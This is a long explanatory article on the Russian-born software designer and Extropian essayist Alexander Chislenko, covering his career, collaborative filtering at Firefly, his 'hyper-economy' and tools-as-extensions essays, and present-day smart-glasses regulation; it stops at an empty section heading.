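# Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko: his software work, his essays and their archive

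## His career, the Extropians and the texts that survive

Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko (1959–2000) was a Russian-born software designer and essayist who moved to Boston in 1989. He worked professionally on collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will value from the ratings of people with similar tastes. He also belonged to the Extropians, a mostly libertarian 1990s community of technology optimists that formed around the philosopher Max More's magazine *Extropy*. He wrote essays for them on information filters, an economy in which software agents (programs that pursue goals on their own initiative) do much of the trading, tools as extensions of their users, and the future of intelligent machines.

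Part of the interest of these essays today lies in how early they are. By 1997 Chislenko was describing glasses that label the objects in front of the wearer, and cars that pay one another for the right of way. The company he kept is another reason to read him. The writer of *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky among the group's prominent members, and argues that the Extropians still influence much of online intellectual culture. Chislenko is not as well known as any of those three, though an anthology of transhumanist writing later gave a chapter to his essay on information filters. (Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits.)

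### From Leningrad to Boston

Fandom's *Alexander Chislenko*, a short biography on a transhumanism wiki, gives his date of birth as 2 December 1959 and his date of death as 8 May 2000. It cites Chislenko's own home page for his move from Leningrad to Boston in 1989. The wiki is the only source for the birth date, but a mailing-list notice also supports the date of death. On Tuesday 9 May 2000, More told the Extropians' list that Chislenko had died on Monday. The notice survives in a reader's reply, Jacob (2000), *Re: Our friend Sasha Chislenko is dead*.

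Almost nothing is on record about Chislenko's thirty years in the Soviet Union. Neither the wiki nor the people who wrote about him after his death mention a university, a degree or a Soviet employer, nor do his surviving mailing list messages. It is unclear whether he trained as a programmer in Leningrad or learned the trade in Boston.

The only fuller account of the emigration comes from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who worked with Chislenko in the late 1990s. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) writes that Chislenko had no Russian passport because he had escaped from the Soviet Union illegally, and no American one because he was a political refugee. Goertzel called him "a man without a country" and recalled that Los Alamos National Laboratory, the weapons and physics laboratory in New Mexico, once invited the two of them to lecture together. They turned the invitation down in disgust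 after learning that Chislenko, without a passport, could not get the security clearance he needed to enter the grounds.

Goertzel's account is more reliable on the Los Alamos invitation, in which he was involved, than on the illegal escape, which he can only have heard about, presumably from Chislenko. The wiki records only that Chislenko "left". Goertzel's essay was also an argument against Extropian politics, written four months after Chislenko's death, with his friend as the main example. He described Chislenko as a man whose hatred of government came from "years of oppression" under the Soviet system, and whose stated beliefs were harsher than the way he lived.

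Outside evidence partly supports one of the more startling claims in Goertzel's essay. Goertzel recalled Chislenko arguing, "tongue only halfway in cheek", that air should be metered and sold, and that people who could not pay should suffocate. He later learned that this was a variation on a libertarian argument that Max More often repeated, in which air gets polluted because nobody owns it. The Observer (1995), in a cover story on More, reported that he proposed privatising the air as an answer to environmental worries, so the argument was circulating among the Extropians before Goertzel wrote it down. The details about suffocation and how serious Chislenko was rest on Goertzel's word.

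The record has a seven-year gap after Chislenko's move to Boston. The first trace of an employer is a Firefly Network address in his email signature, in a message of 26 September 1996, *CONF/ORG* (Chislenko, 1996). Elon University's *Maes, Pattie* describes Firefly, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, co-founded by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, as one of the first to commercialise personalisation and profiling technology. That December Chislenko (1996) mentioned "our ACF software server" (ACF stands for automated collaborative filtering). In March 1997 he told the Extropians that he now worked on the technology professionally, in a message that another list member reposted in *Re: META: traffic-limited list idea*. Microsoft bought Firefly in 1998. It is unclear whether Chislenko left before the sale, with it or after it. His signature in February 1999 names no employer.

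In a message of 29 May, *Re: POLL, and collaborative filtering*, Chislenko (1999) mentioned that "my company, Intelligenesis Corp." was funding his project to filter online discussions. A press release from five weeks earlier (Intelligenesis, 1999) describes the firm as the developer of "the Webmind artificial intelligence architecture" and announces a new chief executive, Andy Siciliano. This was Goertzel's company, which became Webmind Inc., and *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001) also describes Siciliano's arrival as chief executive. Its six founders set out in early 1998 to build the first truly intelligent program, and planned to support themselves meanwhile with software that predicted financial markets from the news. More than once, investors' money reached the bank only a couple of hours before the pay cheques went out. The company closed on 2 April 2001. Goertzel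 does not name Chislenko among the six founders, so "my company" most likely meant the company he worked for.

Chislenko's work in his last months is less clear. Goertzel wrote that Chislenko was one of his co-workers "at the time" of an episode about six months before May 2000. Elsewhere in the same essay, he mentioned an unnamed company where Chislenko was chief technology officer when he died. The simplest reading is that Chislenko left Intelligenesis around the turn of the year for a second start-up. That would fit the wiki's statement that he was involved in "some start-up companies" in 1999 and 2000, but the second firm's name does not appear in any document.

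These jobs did not make Chislenko rich, which bothered him, by Goertzel's account. He often felt that the companies he had worked for had made millions of dollars from his ideas and given him a small share in salary and stock options. Fandom lists two pieces of press coverage, one in Wired News in June 1998 on the net's "chaotic economy" and one in the Wall Street Journal on 1 January 2000.

### The Extropians

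More and a friend, T. O. Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* in August or September 1988, in 50 copies. Goertzel, whose essay supplies these dates, described the contents as a wild mix of life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration, uploading minds into computers and alternative social systems. The magazine's readers became a network, with an email list in 1991, a first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996, which absorbed the paper magazine a year later. By then *Extropy* had several thousand subscribers. The email list charged an annual fee after a free month. Goertzel let his membership lapse when the free month ended, but he admired the consistency.

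"Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, and stood for a set of attitudes: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, rational thinking and an open society. Extropians wanted to live much longer, become more intelligent, and eventually move human personalities into more durable bodies and faster thinking hardware. Other transhumanists wanted the same, but Goertzel thought only the Extropians combined these hopes with libertarian politics. He reported that Extropian doctrine explicitly ruled out socialist Extropians.

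How prominent the politics were depended on the speaker and the audience. When Chislenko advertised a conference in 1997, the accompanying description of Extropy Institute, the organisation More headed, listed longer life, greater intelligence (emotional as well as cognitive), access to space and control over human biology, but did not mention government. He was more open with people he took to be allies. In September 1996 he asked the cypherpunks, a mailing list for people who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography, about other events of "extropian/transhumanist/libertarian/life-extension/cypherpunk interest", as if all five interests had more or less the same audience.

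That message is also the first evidence of Chislenko as an organiser. He was choosing a date for Extro-3, "the Third in the infinite series of Extropian conferences", on behalf of the Extropian Action Team. He proposed two weekends in August 1997, with one in July as a fallback, and asked anyone who knew of a clash to write to him privately. *EXTRO-3* (Chislenko, 1997), the announcement he sent out on 1 June, gives the dates as 9 and 10 August, the later of the two August weekends, and the place as the Doubletree Hotel in San Jose. Saturday was for the future of the body and brain, and Sunday for future infrastructure. The programme included Chislenko himself, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, *Wired*'s executive editor Kevin Kelly, and Robin Hanson.

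The following spring More made Chislenko main editor of *Extropy Online*, the magazine's successor on the web. In *New Main Editor for Extropy Online*, a notice dated 30 April, More (1998) told the list that he was stepping down after eight years of editing and that Chislenko had been his first choice. He cited Chislenko's intellectual accomplishments, his "long and deep familiarity" with the magazine's topics, and his personal qualities. More remained Editor-in-Chief with general oversight of the magazine's direction, while Chislenko took over the daily work of receiving proposals for articles and reviews.

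What came of the editorship is unknown. No list of the pieces Chislenko commissioned or edited has turned up, nor any notice that he gave up the post, and More's announcement of his death calls him a "long-time extropian" without mentioning it. He did stay involved with the group. In *Improving the list* (Chislenko, 1999), he offered to plan new filtering software for the Extropians' mailing list if others would handle the administration and the money. Three months later he sounded a little tired of waiting, and wrote that he had originally hoped the Extropians would do more than expect somebody else to build such tools.

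### The home page and its copies

Chislenko published most of his writing directly on his personal home page, on a server called Lucifer. His signatures from September 1996 to May 1999 include its address, so the site was up for at least the last three and a half years of his life. It held essays, working documents and a page on great thinkers. In May 1999 he pointed list members to texts on the "Semantic Web", collaborative filtering and a scheme for rating messages, and to the plan for his filtering project. Everything was free to read, which Goertzel thought inconsistent with Chislenko's stated view that money measures value.

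The farewells on the Extropians' list in May 2000 suggest who read Chislenko's website. Nigel Jacob had never corresponded with him but had "learned much from him". Sweeney (2000), in *Re: Our friend Sasha Chislenko is dead*, did not know him personally but had read "most if not all" of the site. Sweeney kept a screenful of list messages related to whatever he was thinking about, and two of them were Chislenko's when the news arrived. Yudkowsky (2000), writing under the same subject line, had also never met him and took comfort that his writings would "continue to touch minds, while humanity survives".

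Jeff Davis had met Chislenko once, at a party the previous autumn. Davis (2000), in *Re: Our friend Sasha Chislenko...*, recalled that he had already seen the web page and marvelled at how much there was and how good it was, but the two of them played table tennis and didn't discuss it. Hanson (2000), in *On Sasha, Words Escape Me*, wrote that he was at a loss for words, and he did not mention the essays. People are generous in such messages, so the praise is less useful for judging the essays than the incidental facts that three of these five writers knew Chislenko only through his writing and that one of them had read nearly the whole site.

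More quickly committed Extropy Institute to preserving Chislenko's "web-based thoughts (preferably in multiple places)", subject to permission. In *Sasha did not have cryonics arrangements*, posted in the first hour of 10 May, he wrote that this was the least the group could do (More, 2000). Before the end of May, Bokov (2000) wrote in *Apology* as though the work were done. He wrote that the "source code" was safe forever in list archives and mirrored web pages, and that perhaps somebody would compile a "best of Sasha".

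Extropy Institute lasted only another six years. In its 2006 closing notice, *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future*, the institute declared its mission "essentially completed" and promised to turn its website into a reference library of transhumanism. It is unclear whether Chislenko's pages were ever part of that library, or what condition his original home page is in as of late 2026.

The useful part of More's plan turned out to be "multiple places". The Extropians' list survives in at least two copies, which can be checked against each other. Chislenko's message of 29 May 1999, for instance, is marked 14:48:57 in one archive and 15:48:57 in the other, which is the same second after adjusting for time zones. Two other archives hold his posts to the cypherpunks. The survival of his essays has depended more on strangers. *Technology as Extension of Human Functional Architecture*, the long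 essay in which he proposed the word "fyborg" for a person extended by tools outside the body, was still online in June 2026 on a personal website. That text was taken from an older copy in a collection called The Cyberpunk Project, and the email address under the title is missing a digit that appears in Chislenko's own messages.

Dates become less reliable when texts are copied this way. Fandom dates Chislenko's essays to between 1997 and 1999 and gives 18 July 1999 for the fyborg essay. The surviving copy, *Technology as Extension of Human Functional Architecture* (Chislenko, 1997), has "Published in Extropy Online 1997" at the top and a 1997 copyright line at the bottom. The copy's date is more credible because the two lines agree, and a joke in the text about Netscape Navigator as everyone's favourite vehicle fits 1997 better than mid-1999, when Netscape was losing its market to Microsoft.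 The wiki's date could easily be when the essay was revised or the file was last saved. If 1997 is right, Chislenko published the essay as a contributor, a year before he became the magazine's editor.

The essay also seems to have begun as a talk, since Chislenko refers at one point to "my notes for this speech". It may well be the talk he gave that August at Extro-3, which had a full day on the future of the body and brain, but no surviving programme gives his title to confirm this.

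The wiki's starting date of 1997 is too late in any case, at least for the ideas. On 16 September 1996, in *JP Barlow, democracy and ACF*, Chislenko (1996) discussed a *Wired* article by the internet activist John Perry Barlow and brought collaborative filtering into the argument. Barlow had called American democracy government by a "Hallucinating Mob" driven mad by television. Chislenko opened by spelling out the abbreviation ACF for anyone on the list who had forgotten it, so its readers had evidently heard about it from him before.

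## Information filtering and the hyper-economy

Much of Chislenko's economics rests on collaborative filtering, the idea behind his paid work. He used the name "hyper-economy" for an economy that supplements prices with automated estimates of what a thing is worth to a particular buyer. It is roughly a film recommender applied to everything that people and programs trade.

### How collaborative filtering works

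Collaborative filtering uses the opinions of people with tastes similar to the reader's, because an average of everyone's opinions would ignore the reader's own tastes. *Collaborative Filtering*, an entry on the cybernetics website Principia Cybernetica, describes the usual method in four steps. The system records the preferences of a large group, picks out the people whose preferences resemble the reader's, averages their opinions, and recommends things the reader has not yet judged.

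The example below follows one of the methods that Shardanand and Maes (*Social Information Filtering*, 1995) tested in Ringo, a music recommender at the MIT Media Lab. It is not Chislenko's algorithm. A reader has rated two films and wants to know about a third.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Mean squared difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 5 | 2 | ? | | |
| Neighbour 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
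| Neighbour 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neighbour 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0 |

The system calculates each neighbour's difference from the reader by averaging the squared gaps between their ratings of the films both have seen. Neighbour 1 agrees about Film A and is one point off on Film B, so the difference is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The system ignores anyone whose difference is 2 or more and gives everyone else a weight of (2 − difference)/2. The prediction for Film C is (0.75 × 4 + 0.5 × 2)/(0.75 + 0.5) = 3.2, while the plain average of the three ratings is 3.67. Dropping Neighbour 3, whose tastes are nearly the opposite of the reader's, lowers the average to 3, and the extra weight on Neighbour 1 raises it to 3.2.

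Shardanand and Maes tested this approach by hiding a fifth of the ratings that 1,000 Ringo users had given on a seven-point scale, then predicting them. The plain average missed by 1.3 points overall and by 1.8 points for music that people loved or hated. The best of four personalised methods, which measured similarity by correlation, missed by 1.1 and 1.2 points respectively. The gain was small overall but large for extreme opinions, which a recommender most needs to get right. Ringo also needed many users before it worked well. People wrote in to complain during its first couple of weeks, and only later started calling it "unnervingly accurate".

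### Chislenko at Firefly

According to *Firefly Network*, a Stanford business school case (Brynjolfsson and Charlet, 1998), researchers from the same laboratory founded Firefly in March 1995. The MIT Media Lab's *Intelligent Agent* traces the company to HOMR, a music recommender, and credits Firefly with also connecting users to people who shared their tastes. Co-founder Pattie Maes explained the appeal to Edge, a website of conversations with scientists. When you choose a restaurant, she said, you want recommendations "from people like you" rather than an average of what everyone does.

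The clearest record of Chislenko's work at Firefly is an exchange on the cypherpunks mailing list in December 1996. He had told the list about a trial version of Firefly's website recommendations on My Yahoo!, and list member Dale Thorn replied that the company's older music and film site was a waste of time for anyone with unusual tastes. Chislenko answered that he had rated films by Kurosawa and Tarkovsky and the site had recommended similar ones. He admitted that the recommendations were imperfect, partly because most users were mainstream and partly because the site still ran the first version of the software. The Yahoo service used a newer, "feature-guided" server, which he hoped would solve most of the algorithmic problems. He didn't explain the term, but it presumably means that the software considered the properties of items as well as people's ratings.

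Thorn promised to try Firefly but expected little, because the people who most needed it seemed the least likely to benefit. The worked example shows why, since a reader who disagrees with everyone by more than the cut-off has no neighbours left and gets no prediction.

Chislenko also noticed a fault that more users would not fix. In his essay on collaborative filtering and semantic transports, he warned that the system might match people whose tastes or expertise are underdeveloped with a "laggard" group, which would give them "support but not help in developing beyond their current level". Gregory Houston, a reader of the essay, quoted the passage in February 1997. Better matching makes this problem worse, because the filter predicts what people like now and takes no account of what they would like to become.

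Goertzel wrote that Chislenko led a team implementing some of his own designs at Firefly, and called his recommendation systems "probably the most advanced in the world". Mailing-list posts confirm that Chislenko worked there. They also suggest that he helped with the design, since he wrote of the algorithmic problems "we encountered". In April 1997 another Extropian, Sean Morgan, mentioned his work on rating "movies, web sites, and now books". These posts do not show that he led a team, and the ranking of his systems is the opinion of Goertzel, a friend.

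Microsoft (1998) announced on 9 April 1998 that it had agreed to buy Firefly for an undisclosed sum. It wanted the company mainly for its privacy technology, which let people control the personal details each website received, and it planned to move the office from Cambridge to Redmond, Washington. Chislenko probably did not make the move. On 1 July, More (1998) reposted a Reuters story that placed Chislenko at MIT, in *Internet commerce and economic swings*.

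### Semantic transport

Chislenko saw recommendation software as the beginning of something much larger, which he called semantic transport. In his 1997 essay on technology as an extension of the person, he distinguished three layers of transport (physical, signal and semantic) and argued that progress in each layer exposes a shortage that the next relieves.

Once vehicles and roads let people deliver goods almost anywhere, the difficulty is knowing what to make and who needs it, and the economy stays split into fragments, each with its own information. Signal transports such as the telephone and the internet carry news of what is available and let people exchange ideas regardless of where they live. Chislenko concluded that nation states would wither, though they have proved much more durable than he predicted, and that advanced economies would no longer have a reason to fight over land.

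The signals then pile up too. In his collaborative filtering essay, Chislenko wrote that computers can store and forward messages but cannot determine which ones are worth keeping or who should get them, so they have to handle them all. People understand what messages mean, but each person knows only a few fields, and specialists in different fields rarely meet or use the same terms. Chislenko wanted the communication system itself to make more of the decisions about what to keep, who should receive it, and which centre of knowledge should hear about another's sources. He regarded search engines and collaborative filters as early examples. At an advanced stage, people might serve as "semantic sensors", judging the meaning and value of particular things while machines organise the flow.

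That is a fair description of the neighbours in the worked example, who watch films and report ratings to a program that has no information about the films' content. It also shows that "semantic" overstated what the technology of 1997 could do. A collaborative filter recommends a film to people based on who else liked it. It worked so early because it didn't need to analyse what the film was about.

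### Prices and personal value

In April 1997, members of the Extropians mailing list argued over what was, in effect, a small version of the hyper-economy. Lee Daniel Crocker had proposed that members reward good messages with tokens. Morgan objected that this measured majority opinion. Crocker replied that it did the opposite, since each member would decide how to spend his own tokens, "majority be damned". Morgan answered that if few members care about a rarely discussed subject, few tokens will go to it, and the scheme will be no use to the one person who does care. Morgan wanted a filter "to highlight what *I* like".

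Seven months later, on 20 November, Chislenko (1997) applied similar reasoning to prices in general in *Some thoughts on multi-agent systems and "hyper-economy"*. He wrote that prices do well at representing typical values as numbers and at giving short-sighted, selfish agents a reason to adjust what they produce and consume to the needs of all the others. But prices give buyers very little help in working out what a product is worth for their own needs. People still find that out as they did before there were economies, by trying things and asking around.

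Chislenko thought the reasons for this were practical. Nobody had detailed, usable data on each agent's behaviour, computers and networks were too weak to process it, and transactions cost too much. He expected that as these obstacles disappeared, "a second signalling mechanism" would develop alongside prices, made up of estimates of the value that a particular agent could expect from a product in its own situation. A matrix would replace the single number, with entries for the "value of this object for a purpose P as estimated by an agent A". In the film example, 3.67 is like a price because it is the same for everybody, while 3.2 is one entry in the matrix.

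His definition is slightly unclear about who the value is for. Most of the post concerns the value an agent will get from a product, but in the formula A is whoever makes the estimate. With a film recommender, these are different parties, because the user watches the film and a company's server makes the estimate.

Chislenko suggested large collaborative filtering projects, programs for exchanging links between websites, and targeted advertising as first applications. They would balance the flow of information among the creators, consumers, providers and sponsors of web content. Later systems might recommend diets and insurance plans, or find the cheapest tool for a job. He also expected new financial instruments for weighing and trading particular uses and risks. In Goertzel's version, a shopping agent buys lettuce for you, and there are futures and options on lettuce. Chislenko compared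 the plan to psychohistory, the science of predicting whole societies in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, but said his own goal was more modest and "seems actually achievable". He was already building simple versions on the internet, but could not pay anybody to help. In the same post, he imagined minds assembled from many specialised parts.

Chislenko was right about the gap, but economists had already studied it for decades as imperfect information. In *Speculative Microeconomics for Tomorrow's Economy*, DeLong and Froomkin (1999) list "transparency" among the conditions a market needs to work well, meaning that buyers must be able to see what they need and what is for sale. Someone shopping for software often can't tell whether it will run on their computer, or whether the maker will still offer support next year. Chislenko's personal estimates look more like a good remedy for this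 market failure than a new kind of economy.

A price alone can sometimes show the particular value. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which AI agents bid virtual money for the chance to work on each stage of a task. Useful agents earn money, while unhelpful ones lose it and may drop out, and the researchers read the prices as signals of which agent suits which job. The system needs no separate matrix because the agents get feedback on one small task after another. Chislenko's idea has the most to offer in cases like choosing an insurance plan, where a person gets very little feedback until something goes wrong.

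### Price wars, free riders and false neighbours

Chislenko tested part of the idea with his own model, and the results were discouraging. They were very similar to those of a simulation by Jeffrey Kephart of IBM, reported in New Scientist (1998), with 10 information providers, 10 brokers and 1,000 customers. Kephart's software agents reacted so fast to price changes that price wars were constant, profits swung wildly, and brokers often dropped customers who had become unprofitable. Chislenko compared running such an economy to controlling a car at 500 miles an hour. The June 1998 Wired News piece on the net's "chaotic economy" was presumably about the same work.

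Kephart (1998) gave several reasons to expect more price wars among agents than among people. Agents have less inertia than human shoppers, new prices may cost less to compute and advertise, and location matters much less for information than for "carrots and carwashes". In a post the previous November, Chislenko had listed the disappearance of distance among the foundations of a new kind of system, but by the summer it also looked like a cause of instability. No description of Chislenko's model has turned up, so it is unclear whether his agents had personal estimates to guide them or only prices. This could matter because buyers who know what suits them have less reason to rush to the cheapest seller.

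His post also did not say who would pay for the estimates. DeLong and Froomkin describe an online merchant, Bob, who spends heavily on a database that helps customers discover things they will like. Alice uses it to choose an item, then has a price-comparison program find the same item at a rival, who can charge less because he has no database to maintain. The conflict was real. By March 1997, a third of the music shops that BargainFinder, an early comparison program, tried to query had blocked it.

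Ratings have the same weakness, because anyone who sees them can use them without paying. Collaborative filtering partly solves this, because users have to enter their own tastes to get advice, which adds to the database that serves everyone else. But somebody still has to watch each new film without a prediction, and every user does better by letting others go first. The problem is worst for new systems. According to Principia Cybernetica, thousands of people must each rate dozens of items before the advice becomes reliable. One way to reduce the problem is to infer people's preferences from what they buy, as Amazon did.

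According to Goertzel, Chislenko proposed paying people for reviews, and paying more for reviews that others rated highly. Scientists would earn money from their papers in the same way. If readers can get the reviews free, however, the money probably has to come from advertisers. DeLong and Froomkin explain that an American television network that sells its viewers' attention will prefer a programme that 30 million people find slightly better than doing nothing to one that fascinates 500,000, because its income no longer depends on how much anybody wants the programme. This is a problem for Chislenko's plan, which includes targeted advertising among its first applications and aims to measure what things are worth to individuals. His 1999 filtering project, which Intelligenesis funded, used none of these schemes. He told the Extropians that the code would be open-source and that a Russian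 team was writing it.

Once ratings affect what people buy, there is a reason to fake them. In the worked example, suppose the distributor of Film C knows the reader's two ratings and opens an account that copies them, then gives Film C a 5. The fake account has a difference of 0 and a weight of 1, and the prediction rises from 3.2 to 4. The same trick would move the plain average by only a third of a point. Personal matching makes the filter accurate by giving more weight to people whose ratings are close to the reader's, so a single account that copies those ratings can change the prediction considerably.

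In February 1999, while the Extropians were discussing how to improve their list, Yudkowsky proposed giving every subscriber a different, unpredictable code for rating each message, to prevent forgery and multiple voting. The codes would stop outsiders and people who vote twice, but not genuine subscribers who rate dishonestly. Shoppers may also have good reason to lie. DeLong and Froomkin expected shops to use profiles like Alice's to show her better goods, to charge her as much as she could afford, or both. They expected customers to respond by inventing personas. A filter that compares customers would then use these personas to make recommendations to other people.

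The interviewer who spoke to Maes for Edge objected that, outside the laboratory, the agent that advises you will usually belong to a bookseller or a search company. Honest ratings would not solve this problem. Firefly's privacy tools could limit what such a company knew about its users, but not whose interests its recommendations served. Similar complaints have continued since Firefly. *Recommender Systems and Collaborative Filtering*, a page of research notes updated in 2025, remarks on the slide from the "collectivist optimism" of Shardanand and Maes to intrusive advertisements that follow people around the internet. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* says that AI agents save customers time but offer little transparency, and that companies have no incentive to provide more.

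### Goertzel's objection

Goertzel worried more about what the hyper-economy would leave out than about whether it would work. He summed up Chislenko's future as "a large mass of money buzzing around in small bits", which would lead people and programs to deal with one another out of greed. He had raised the general objection on the Extropians' mailing list in about 1995 or 1996. He argued that compassion means feeling what others feel and acting for their good without asking for anything in return, and that cultures and societies could not have evolved without it. He concluded that not all human interaction is economic, nor should it be. He got a few hostile replies and some impassioned ones in the style of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, and then the list returned to its other topics.

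The Extropians had a better case than those replies suggest. In the principles Goertzel quotes, they prefer "bargaining over battling, and exchange over compulsion", and someone who had left the Soviet Union had reason to think the alternative to exchange could be compulsion rather than kindness. Prices are also better than compassion at steering goods towards the people who will give up the most for them, and production towards whoever can do it most cheaply, because nobody needs to know or care about the strangers involved. Goertzel himself thought it plausible, but wrong, that free markets would turn out to be the best way to help the poor. He was bothered by how little attention libertarians paid to whether they would.

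The hyper-economy in Chislenko's 1997 post mostly adds information to a market and does not require people to charge for their opinions. Ringo's users rated thousands of albums for no pay, and some also wrote reviews. DeLong and Froomkin thought that curiosity and the respect of one's peers would keep producing a good deal of useful work alongside money. Goertzel's objection is much stronger against the version he heard from Chislenko in person, in which agents "dispense small payments for everything". In that economy, a matrix could record that a medicine is worth a great deal to somebody with no money, but the medicine would still go to people who could pay for it.

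## Tools as extensions of the person

The three layers of transport are part of a longer argument about why people use tools. In *Technology as Extension of Human Functional Architecture*, Chislenko started from evolution, in a sense broad enough to cover crystals, animals, societies and software, and went on to describe glasses that make liars appear to have long noses.

### Why people use detachable tools

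Chislenko argued that competing systems need complexity, integration and what he called liquidity. Complexity lets a system do more, and integration makes its parts work together. A system is liquid if its parts can change and recombine and if its structure does not depend on the material that carries it, as a wave crosses a pond without taking the water along. These qualities conflict, since a tightly integrated system is hard to rearrange.

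Organisms are a compromise between integration and flexibility. The parts of a body are closely connected, which lets it become complex, but bodies are temporary, and the ecologies and societies they form can regroup. Evolution could not simply keep adding functions to the body, though. A body with every useful function built in would be clumsy, because it would have to carry all its equipment everywhere while using one piece at a time. It would also evolve slowly, because the more functions a body has, the less a small improvement in any one of them affects survival, and the more weakly natural selection favours that improvement.

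In this account, humans got around both problems by becoming a general-purpose core that takes on attachments, either temporarily or, through learning, permanently. People can then test and improve each attachment separately. They can replace a bad spade with a better one the same day, which a mole can't do with its claws.

This is a good explanation of why tools are useful. It is weaker as history, because Chislenko gave no archaeological evidence and did not explain why so few other animals did the same. His remark that accepting an attachment takes a lot of learning and practice may partly explain this, since detachable tools are much less useful to an animal that learns slowly.

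### Kinds of extension

Chislenko defined technology as anything intentionally designed, even if it has no physical form. He then sorted extensions by their position relative to the body and by what they do.

| Kind | What it does | Example from the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment or interface | Comes between a person and the surroundings | A shovel |
| Implant | Works inside the body | An artificial bone |
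| Functional implant | Serves an internal function, possibly from outside the body | A thermometer that shows your own temperature |
| Pseudo-implant | Works outside the body but feels like a natural ability | A filter that makes your name jump out of a page of text |
| Wrapper | Handles all or most of a function's contact with the world | Clothes |

Function matters more than position in classifying these tools. An X-ray receptor is an attachment even under the skin, because it senses the outside world, and a thermometer in a drawer is a kind of implant, because it measures conditions inside the body. Whether something is a pseudo-implant depends on how it feels to the user. Whether it is a wrapper depends on how much of a function it takes over, so a car is a wrapper for travel, while a walking stick is only an aid. The same object can fit several categories. Glasses that processed everything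 their wearer saw would be an interface, a wrapper and, if they worked smoothly enough, a pseudo-implant.

Chislenko's second classification sorts extensions by what they do, such as moving things, sensing or storing. His examples of sensors include a belt that buzzes on whichever side of the waist faces north. His example for memory is the "remembrance agent" that Brad Rhodes and Thad Starner built at the MIT Media Lab. It recorded what happened around its user and brought it up again in similar situations. He also distinguished passive tools from agents that find things to do for their owner. Even a mousetrap makes decisions in his sense, because it carries out logic its owner delegated to it.

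A cyborg combines living tissue and machinery in one body, while a fyborg, short for "functional cyborg", keeps its technology outside the body. Fandom gives contact lenses, hearing aids and mobile phones as examples of such technology. Chislenko expected external tools to stay ahead of implants for a while because the body has no clean internal connections for devices, whereas its external interfaces are much more flexible. Most implants of the time also only repaired an existing function. The evolutionary argument also supports external tools, since a phone is much easier to replace than an implant.

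Wendy Bounds's January 2000 article in the Wall Street Journal may have been about the same subject, judging by its title, which Fandom gives as "A Total Makeover".

### Enhanced reality

The most detailed proposals in the essay concern "enhanced reality", which means altering what people perceive in real time, before it reaches their senses. Chislenko imagined smart glasses that could label objects with their names, mark anything radioactive with a skull and crossbones, and hide advertisements. They could show noise as fog while the wearer enjoyed the quiet, and give a long nose to anyone with a reputation for lying. He thought contact with "raw reality" might become as rare as eating raw meat.

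The long nose would be as open to fake ratings as a film recommender. Fake ratings would also do more damage, because a long nose on someone's face is harder to ignore than a number beside a film title.

Chislenko saw that these glasses would cause disputes over who controls perception. He asked whether you could turn your neighbours into pigs or see them naked, whether you could demand that strangers' glasses erase you, and whether the government would define an "approved perception of reality". He called the freedom to distort your own view of the world as much as you like "freedom of impression". He left the questions open, but demanding to be erased differs from turning your neighbours into pigs because it affects what other people see.

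Smart glasses are now on sale, but most of their common uses are ordinary. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) lists music, phone calls, photographs, video, translation and live streaming, and adds that some models display information to the wearer. Much of the public argument is about the people in front of the camera. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports a study by the German group HateAid in which 61% of adults did not recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal. The board wants bright lights, sounds or voice cues, according to Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign*. Its statement is not binding, although the EU data protection law behind it is.

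Other rules cover particular places. *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that New York has banned smart glasses from all 1,240 of its courts. Chislenko had wondered whether courts that keep out cameras would one day have to restrict visitors' visual memory, and this ban is a step in that direction. The G7 DPAs (2026), the privacy regulators of seven large economies, mention exam rooms with similar rules. In November the Dutch regulator advised consumers to hold off buying AI camera glasses for general use, and Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's. Soares expects a ruling by 24 December.

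In *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, Ambrose (2026) opposes rules aimed at one technology and prefers using existing laws against misuse, along with a comprehensive US federal privacy law. This approach leaves more room for freedom of impression, but it works less well against secret recording, because people can't complain about being filmed if they don't know it happened.

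The name tags have come closest to reality. SmarterArticles' blog post *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026) relays a *WIRED* report that the phone app for Meta's glasses contained a dormant face-recognition system called NameTag. It could match a face against stored profiles without notifying the person. Meta called the feature "purely exploratory" and removed the code a day after the report. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Norway Considers Ban On Meta Glasses' New Facial Recognition Features* that by September Norway was considering restrictions on the glasses over face recognition.

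The essay focuses almost entirely on how enhanced reality affects the wearer, and overlooks how the glasses affect everyone else. Willison (2026) quotes the technology journalist Nilay Patel, who argues that glasses that overlay images on the world have to record it continuously. No chip that fits in the frame can process the recorded images, so the glasses must send them to remote computers, unless the wearer puts up with a bulky headset and a battery pack. This makes erasure especially awkward, because glasses have to recognise people to hide them. Anyone who wanted to disappear from strangers' view would first have to let the strangers' glasses identify them.

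Berens, in *Face*, worries that wearers of advertising-funded glasses might be unable to tell what is real from what an advertiser has added. Chislenko expected the same device to remove advertisements. Which of them proves right probably depends on who pays for the glasses.

### What counts as an extension

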